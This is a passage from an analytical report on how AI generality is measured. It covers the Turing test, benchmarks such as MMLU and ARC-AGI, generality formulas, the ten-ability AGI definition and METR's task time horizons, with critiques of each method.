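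The Turing test is also a poor proxy for breadth, as ELIZA's near-tie with GPT-4o showed. Melanie Mitchell drew a similar lesson in *Science* in 2024, suggesting that sounding fluent "is not conclusive proof of general intelligence" (quoted in afairless, 2024, *What I Read*). Dropping the test for this reason is fair even to someone who believes GPT-4o is general, because the objection is to the test.

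Mancoridis and colleagues applied much the same criterion to definitions. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. The models did worse when they had to use the concepts. They answered just over a quarter of yes-or-no questions about examples incorrectly, where guessing would get half wrong, and failed 40% of the time when producing or editing examples. GPT-4o clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. A person who could explain the scheme that well would rarely fail in that way, so a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding from these models than from a student.

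The argument depends on how people would do, because a critic can't fairly call a machine narrow for a lapse that wouldn't make them call a person narrow. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to spot it in a story. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds close parallels in human behaviour for many of the failures that critics cite as proof that language models don't really reason, such as solving one version of a problem and failing another with the same structure.

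Critics who use this criterion must also accept the result when a later model succeeds. Mancoridis and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2025, and their example is no longer an objection to a later model that can both explain and write the rhyme. Critics may then look for another failure, but if they can find one only by trying ever more obscure tasks, that difficulty is evidence that the system has become broader.

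## Scores across many tasks

A benchmark, unlike the hand-picked examples in the Microsoft report on GPT-4, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers count every failure as well as every success. But it can measure breadth only if one system can attempt many kinds of task. Hardly any systems could do this before 2019, and an early effort to score some systems anyway ran into most of the problems that researchers later argued about.

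### An IQ test for search engines and Siri

Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to score search engines, voice assistants and people on one scale. They divided intelligence into four abilities: taking in knowledge, mastering it, creating new knowledge and giving it out. They measured these with fifteen subtests and calculated a system's "AI IQ" as a weighted sum of the results. In 2014 Google scored 26.5, against 55.5 for six-year-olds and 97 for eighteen-year-olds. In tests that began in 2016, Google scored 47.28 and Siri 23.94.

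Liu and colleagues' numbers look like human IQs but are closer to exam marks. A human IQ compares a person with others of the same age, and the average is 100 by design. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (2015) explains that each subtest had four questions, worth 25 points each, and a system got the points if the first result it returned within three minutes contained the right answer. A search engine could therefore earn full marks by finding a page on which somebody else had answered the question. If the testers couldn't enter a question, the system got zero, so a system that couldn't receive a picture scored the same as one that received it but failed to understand it.

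The average also hid how few things the systems could do. In *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (2015), the German search engine Bellnet got full marks on two of the fifteen subtests and zero on the rest. The Korean engine Naver and the Czech engine Seznam each scored 400 out of a possible 1,500, but Seznam's IQ of 18 put it in the published top thirteen, while Naver's was too low to make the list. The difference must have come from the weights.

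Still, the low scores correctly reflected the systems' narrow range of abilities. Google's score of 47 did not mean that it could do nearly everything a six-year-old can, and nobody seems to have thought so.

### One model, many tasks

In the late 2010s, developers who wanted a program to translate or answer questions usually trained it on thousands of labelled examples of that task. This training is called fine-tuning when the model has already learned from a large body of text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, describes systems built in these ways as "narrow experts".

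OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict text, then tested it on reading comprehension, translation, summarising and question answering without further training. Its scores were mostly poor. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) noted in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-2 had answered only 4% of the questions in one well-known set and was more than 35 points behind the best systems on a reading comprehension test. But unlike Siri, GPT-2 could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it to do.

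Brown and colleagues' model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. They tested it in three settings. In "zero-shot" it received only an instruction, in "one-shot" an instruction and one worked example, and in "few-shot" usually between 10 and 100 examples. One illustration begins with the instruction "Translate English to French", gives a few English words with their French equivalents, such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese" and an arrow. The model has to continue the text, and the natural continuation is "fromage". The model's parameters stay the same from one task to the next, and only the text it is given changes.

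The table shows some of the GPT-3 results listed in *A survey on GPT-3* (2022). Each row has its own scale, and higher numbers are better.

| Task | GPT-3, instruction only | GPT-3, with examples | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |

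GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words and use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing its definition once. It did badly on some tests of whether one statement follows from another.

GPT-3's results across many tasks were much better evidence of generality than a high score on any one of them would have been. GPT-3 did well by Goertzel's criterion, since a person could switch it to a completely different task by typing a new sentence instead of reprogramming it. The improvement from examples also suggests that some of the zero-shot failures occurred because the prompt didn't make the task clear. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples or recognised one from its training. The difference is very important for predicting how the model will handle a task unlike anything on the web, though it hardly affects a user who wants a document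 translated.

### Tests that wore out

Researchers had already begun to combine tests. GLUE, released in 2018, averaged scores on nine language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The best systems passed its human score within about a year, and they passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, in early 2021. But developers typically fine-tuned a separate copy of their model for each task, so a high GLUE score usually came from several specialized models rather than a single general one.

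MMLU (2020) was better suited to models like GPT-3. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and a model can attempt all of them without special training. GPT-3 got about 44% right, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 got 86% in 2023, and later models saturated the test, as researchers put it. Their scores were so close to the maximum that the remaining differences meant little, partly because some of the answers in the test's key are wrong.

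BIG-bench (2022) had more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors, many of whom were trying to find things that language models couldn't do. Researchers later grouped 23 tasks on which models still trailed the average human rater as BIG-Bench Hard. Models then improved on those too, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard followed in 2025.

Saturating a benchmark is weaker evidence of generality than it seems. A model that has saturated MMLU has wide knowledge, since it can answer exam questions in 57 subjects, but every question is the same kind of task, which is to read a short text and choose one of four answers. The score can't show that a model forgets everything between conversations.

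Judging generality from many scores also requires accounting for how uneven they are. Suppose two systems each take tests in ten subjects, and each test has ten questions that get steadily harder. The first system correctly answers only the six easiest questions in every subject. The second correctly answers every question in six subjects and none in the other four. Both get 60 of the 100 questions right, so their average scores are the same.

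### A factor shared by hundreds of models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for such correlations. A test's "loading" is its correlation with a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. In human data, the largest factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation across tests, and psychologists call it general intelligence.

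Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a similar factor among models. They took public scores for 3,862 language models, removed apparent near-copies, and kept 591. The scores came from 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, several of them from MMLU. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. It accounted for 92% of the differences between models on one set of mathematics questions, which had a loading of 0.96.

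The general factor describes differences within a group of models, so it doesn't show that language models have more general intelligence than people. Those differences also have more ordinary explanations, including size and shared training. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the factor and accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in it, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. A bigger model may simply be better at everything, much as ten-year-olds do better than five-year-olds on nearly any test. Many public models are also adjusted versions of the same few originals, and comparing their names, as Ilić and Gignac did, won't remove the effect of that shared origin.

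A strong factor also doesn't show that any one model is broad. If someone tested 591 pocket calculators, some with failing batteries, scores for addition, subtraction and multiplication would rise and fall together almost perfectly. The factor would be very strong even though the calculators could only do arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than AGI because none of their tests involved pictures, memory span or speed. They also left open whether the models showed intelligence or only "achievement", meaning skill acquired by training on similar material.

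Factor analysis is of little use for Even and Uneven, because finding a factor requires a large group of systems. If the two were part of a group in which all ten subjects had similar loadings, they would get nearly the same score on the common factor, because that score is a kind of weighted average.

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so the people in the experiments who guessed a model's abilities from one answer had some reason to extrapolate. But correlations between whole tests can't show which questions a particular model will miss.

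### A formula for generality

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose a measure of generality that applies to a single system. They consider a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low. This separates the system's breadth from its level of performance, which they call capability.

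To apply it, a tester first gives every task a difficulty, then draws a curve showing what share of the tasks the system solves at each difficulty. Capability, C, is the area under the curve. A second quantity, M, is the same area with each part multiplied by its difficulty, so successes on hard tasks count for more. The measure is then:

spread = √(2M − C²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

If a system solves everything up to difficulty C and nothing beyond it, M is half of C². The spread is then zero and the generality is infinite. The spread increases with every easy task the system misses and every hard one it solves instead.

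If difficulty runs from 0 to 10, Even solves every question up to difficulty 6 and none above it, so its C is 6 and its M is 18. Its spread is √(2 × 18 − 6²) = 0, which makes it perfectly general. Uneven solves 60% of the questions at every difficulty. Its C is also 6, but its M is 30, so its spread is √(2 × 30 − 6²) = √24, or about 4.9, and its generality is about 0.2. The formula distinguishes two systems with the same average score.

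Accounting for difficulty can also reverse a judgment based on scores alone. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. One gets a similar mark on every task, while the other fails two tasks completely. The second is more general by their measure, although the first looks broader. The second failed only hard tasks and was reliable on easy ones, while the first missed questions at every level of difficulty, including all those from one subject. In the same way, if Uneven's four failed subjects were harder than the other six, it would have done everything up to a certain difficulty and would be perfectly general too.

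The researchers used the measure to compare 48 people with 12 programs on letter series, in which the task is to work out the missing letter. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions did very well overall, but they solved some difficult series of that type and missed simple ones that followed another pattern. By this measure they were less general than most of the people, which an average score would not have shown.

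The measure depends heavily on how the tester defines difficulty. In another of their examples, 419 programs sorted iris flowers into species. A type of decision tree was the most general program under one definition of difficulty, and a support vector machine, a quite different technique, was the most general under another. Language models make the choice of definition harder. If human error rates define difficulty, ChatGPT's curve on Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems is nearly flat, like Uneven's, and its generality is low for its capability. That might mean it does poorly on some kinds of problem, or only that human difficulty is the wrong scale for it.

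A system can also have infinite generality without being very capable. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which introduced an earlier form of the measure, points out that two systems with the same generality can behave very differently. One that does only the simplest task in every subject is as general as one that does everything, so the generality score is informative only alongside capability.

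### Ten abilities and one percentage

Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU, took a more direct approach in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, Hendrycks and his many co-authors used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. They chose ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, so a total of 100% means AGI.

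| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
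| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The individual rows are more useful than the total because they show that a system can be expert at some tasks and weak at others that people find easier. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, which nearly every adult does all day. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that such models are narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at some specific tasks. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing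 all the individual scores with the total.

Even and Uneven would again tie, at 60%, because the total is an average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that averaging lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. He instead averages over a range of means that are increasingly sensitive to low scores, from the arithmetic mean through the geometric mean to the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any score is. Even still scores 60%, but Uneven drops to about 16%. Fourati's figures are 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, for which the ordinary average in the version he used was 58%.

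Fourati is right that an average hides a missing ability, but his own method is partly arbitrary. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny number. With the number he chose, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. If he had replaced zeros with 1%, it would be nearly 40%, with no change in what GPT-5 can do. He also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a separate reasoning test, which were roughly 10% and 18% depending on the version. But there is no reason to expect percentages on two different tests to match, so the resemblance proves little.

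### Who chooses the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to emphasise breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66% and GPT-4 would score 35%. If the three memory abilities counted double instead, the scores would be 50% and 25%. GPT-5 still appears much broader than GPT-4 under either weighting, but its score varies too much for the claim that it was 57% of the way to AGI to be taken literally.

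Weights also matter within each ability. Avoiding invented facts is worth four points of the total, and planning is worth only one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that such decisions were made specifically to judge AI, so an established theory of human abilities doesn't justify them, and the people who made them should disclose them. It also notes that the definition doesn't state whether it is enough for a system to perform when a person prompts it.

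The list of abilities is a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but uses only five domains, one of which is sensory and motor ability, and marks each as 0, 0.5 or 1. Including that domain puts a language model without a body at a disadvantage it doesn't have on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

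Scores on some of the ten abilities also reflect how humanlike a system is more than how broad it is. Three points depend on whether the system's voice sounds natural and keeps up a fluid conversation, and others depend on reaction time. A system with a flat voice and slow responses could still do a very wide range of work.

GPT-5's zero for memory raises a similar problem. People get round a model's forgetfulness by giving it a set of documents to read at the start of each session, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "contortions" that create a "brittle illusion" of generality. Their criticism is fair for tasks that take weeks, because the set of documents grows too large. But a forgetful person who keeps good notes can hold a job, and someone who counts only completed tasks should give the model the same credit. Whether the zero makes GPT-5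 narrow therefore depends partly on whether generality means doing many tasks or having the faculties that people use to do them.

Later models may well have a different profile, but as of August 2026 the project's website gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a body for researchers in the field, instead lists separate test scores for OpenAI's Astra: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks). These scores may not show another uneven profile, because the tests weren't made to be equally hard, and the lower score on Terminal-Bench could mean only that its tasks are more difficult. The society adds that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence.

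### How the machine got the answer

All these methods use the scores as they are, although a model may have seen the questions in training, as Bubeck's team feared of GPT-4. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for overlaps with their tests. They concluded that the overlaps had little effect on most tests, and they marked or left out results that looked inflated. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or writing similar new ones. They define each ability by a description of the task, so testers can replace questions that become too familiar. This makes cheating harder, but it also means that two testers can reach different totals for the same model.

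Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that a correct answer does not show how a system reached it, even if no test question has leaked. A method that works only for that test would produce the same answer as one that works for many problems. His example is chess, which programs mastered by searching through possible moves, without general intelligence. He considers human intelligence tests especially unsuitable for machines. A large vocabulary is a useful sign of intelligence in a child, who has to learn words from experience, but a model's designers decide what vocabulary it has.

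Roitblat is right about any single test, but the objection weakens as the tests become more varied. It is harder to believe that a model has a separate trick for translation, trivia, calculus and finding typing errors, particularly when its makers didn't prepare it for each one. The objection still has some force, because the makers trained the model on an enormous amount of text that covers all of these tasks, and broad training could produce broad success that stops abruptly outside what the text covers. Roitblat also argues that people do nearly all of the real problem solving for these models, since they supply the data, the design and the goal. That argument is about who deserves the credit, and it doesn't need to be settled to find out which tasks a finished model can do.

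### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose to stop asking about intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that a system should do many kinds of task, that a fixed set of tasks can represent them, and that a real property called intelligence lies behind the scores. They keep only the first. To show that it is enough by itself, they imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who prepares a robot for only the first two sports gets one that fails at polo, and an engineer who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" finds that the sports make incompatible demands. An engineer who aims for good results across all three sports needs neither of the other two assumptions. The thought experiment assumes its conclusion, but they also give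 more concrete evidence that the models with the best scores on puzzle tests of intelligence were often not the ones that users preferred or that did best on practical tasks.

This change of subject is sensible because it avoids the dispute with Roitblat. A claim about the range of tasks a system can do doesn't imply anything about how it does them. The proposed measurement is less convincing. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a system's average performance across a range of tasks, which makes Even and Uneven equally general. They then argue, correctly, that an average can't distinguish between systems that fail at different tasks, and turn to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of spread.

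However, the formula they print differs from the original. It measures how far a system's successes lie from their own average difficulty. On the scale from 0 to 10, it gives Even a generality of 0.24 and Uneven 0.14, which is the right order. But a system that solved every task would get only 0.11, and one that solved only tasks between difficulty 6 and 7 would get about 3.5. The original formula gives the system that solves everything infinite generality and the specialist a far lower value, so the 2021 paper is the better source for the measure.

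Even with the right formula, the tester has to decide which tasks to include and how often each should appear. These decisions weight the score, just as Hendrycks and colleagues' ten points per ability do. A hospital and a software company could each test the same model on a fair sample of their own work and reach opposite conclusions about how general it is.

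## Tests on unfamiliar and long tasks

Developers who know which tasks are in a test can prepare a system for them. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a theory of intelligence around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task, either by programming in knowledge of it or by training on enough examples. The resulting score reflects how much they prepared the system for that task and is a poor guide to how it would do on another.

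Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for. In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows about a task at the start, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from the practice. Suppose two programs with the same starting knowledge become equally good at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. By Chollet's measure, the program that needed only ten games is far more intelligent. Nobody can calculate exact values, because he defined the quantities by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can find. The formula is useful mainly as a guide to designing tests.

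A system can have a wide range of abilities even if it learns slowly. One trained on every existing office task would be very general, and an employer might not care how efficiently it had learned. But nobody can train a system on tasks that don't exist yet, and efficient learning is the best reason to expect it to cope with them.

### Coloured grids

Chollet published the paper with a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It consists of puzzles made of coloured squares. In one puzzle, each example shows a black grid with green lines, some of which form closed loops, next to a copy in which the black squares inside the loops have turned yellow. After a few such pairs, the solver gets a new grid with larger and more tangled loops and has to colour it correctly, square by square.

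Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one helps little with the next. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet thought it was fair to assume that people and machines share these ideas.

Language models did badly at first. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, when models were already scoring close to the maximum on many exam-style benchmarks. Chollet and other sceptics concluded that language models mostly applied patterns from their training and could not adapt to anything really new.

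That verdict lasted until December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% on puzzles that had not been published, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Some commentators called it AGI. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, but he didn't think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, so by his argument part of its skill came from that practice rather than from an ability to generalize.

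Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles often combine several rules, but at least two people in their trials had solved each one within two attempts. OpenAI's public release of o3 solved about 3% of them, and the talk of AGI died down. The best of 15,154 entries in that year's contest scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Contestants had limited computing power, so this score did not measure what the largest models could do. Many entries used a "refinement loop", which repeatedly drafts, checks and revises a solution to each puzzle. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was scoring 92.5%.

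### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to work them out by trying actions and seeing what changes on the screen, and then plan how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so a machine can't do well by trying everything.

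People could solve every game, but the best early score for a language model was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to R&D World. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from that period, based its conclusion on GPT-5.5's score of 0.43%. That conclusion was fair for the models then available but out of date by early September. The table shows some of the scores in *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

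| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solves most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but almost none of the games. Most people would expect a person that good at the puzzles to manage the games too. The first two tests were meant to measure adaptation to new tasks in general, but a model could score high on them and still fail almost completely when it had to find the goal for itself.

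### Astra's two scores

Astra's score of 99.95% depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The foundation's standard harness lets the model carry notes from one request to the next, but the model loses any reasoning it didn't write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long sessions. The table gives the score and total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at four settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

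| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. A reader who saw only one of these scores would conclude either that Astra was still well behind people at learning unfamiliar games or that it had caught up. The choice of harness also mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at any effort setting with the standard harness.

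OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, used the higher figure and described the test as saturated. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to a declaration of the "AGI era" based on that figure. There are good reasons to prefer the lower score. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so differences in score come from the models. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Deciding what is worth writing down is part of learning a game, and a model that can't do it reliably has a weakness.

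However, the standard harness gives Astra a handicap that no human player had. People who took the test remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, while Astra had to reconstruct its thinking from notes. The adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, preserves and condenses the model's own reasoning. That would not reveal the rules of a game that the model hadn't worked out, so The Next Web's headline goes too far. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests raised GPT-4.5's score without giving it any new ability, but the adapter enabled Astra to efficiently complete games that it otherwise could not.

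The higher score is thus better for comparing Astra with people or predicting what customers will get when they use it with OpenAI's software, while the lower one is better for comparing models. The adapter was new in September, so GPT-5.6's 7.78% in July probably came from the standard harness, and the two-month improvement between the models is better described as a rise from about 8% to 63% than from 8% to 100%.

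### What the games show about Astra

Astra scored 98.6% in the run with maximum effort and the adapter. In that run it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. The median for each level includes only players who completed it, so people who gave up don't make the comparison easier for Astra. ARC Prize had wrongly expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

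Astra's notes suggest how it did so well. It wrote down the positions of objects, the effect of each control and its planned moves in a shorthand it made up for the game. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards, then added others for combat and predicting patrols. The people in the trials couldn't run code, so that run can't be compared with theirs.

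ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, "as efficiently as a human can". On these games, Astra meets the efficiency requirement if efficiency is measured in actions, but not if it is measured in money. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, paying one person to attempt all 135 games would cost around $1,700. Astra's 99.9% run cost more than ten times as much and covered only part of the set.

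The games are much further from establishing the first half of the definition, "any skill". ARC Prize said when it launched the test that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it did not claim that Astra was AGI. It pointed out that the games are small and closed, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player never has to deal with other people, bad luck or a goal that changes halfway through.

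Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the result was impressive but not proof of AGI. He had argued for years that AI needed explicit models of the world, written in symbols, and he felt vindicated by Astra's shorthand. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was. He had not been able to try the system, but he expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks.

Chollet's argument also applies to his own test. Hiding the games used for scoring prevents a model from memorising the solutions, but a developer can still train it on the public games or on thousands of similar ones built for the purpose. Such practice could teach a model to explore an unknown game efficiently without helping it to learn, say, a new accounting system. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic achieved high scores in quick succession, but the scores alone don't show whether this came from a real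 advance in learning or from extensive practice on similar games.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The games are unfamiliar but short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on longer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person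 would.

The figure falls steeply if the agent has to be more reliable. METR's estimates for GPT-5, which tdo posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. METR's curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply that k is about 0.8, which gives it roughly a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. Its horizon for 99% reliability would be about half a minute, so whether it "can do two-hour tasks" depends heavily on the success rate required. The half-minute figure is calculated from the curve, not measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

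A 50% horizon is an average over tasks on which a model's reliability can vary widely. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew only the average would have to check everything, because they couldn't tell which tasks were safe to delegate.

A strict threshold can also be unfair to machines, because people fail more often on long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR measures human reliability on each task but normally compares AI with a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

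### The latest horizons

Like other benchmarks, METR's task set has become too easy to measure the newest models well. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses than the times for shorter ones. In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and by May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

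On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is rough.

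The trend is more certain than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler recalculated it under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

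A long horizon is evidence of depth more than breadth, although a week-long software project does require several abilities, such as planning, debugging and recovering from mistakes. METR says a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The size of those differences would be a better measure of generality than the longest horizon. A system that could program for a week but handle only five minutes of a negotiation would be narrower than one that could manage a day of each.

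### Work without an answer key

METR's original tasks also had clear instructions and results that a computer could check. Real jobs often have neither, and METR found that agents did worse when tasks were messier and when people judged the whole result.

The November update therefore included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. There were too few such tasks to establish a trend like the one for software.

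Companies' records of their own work show a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

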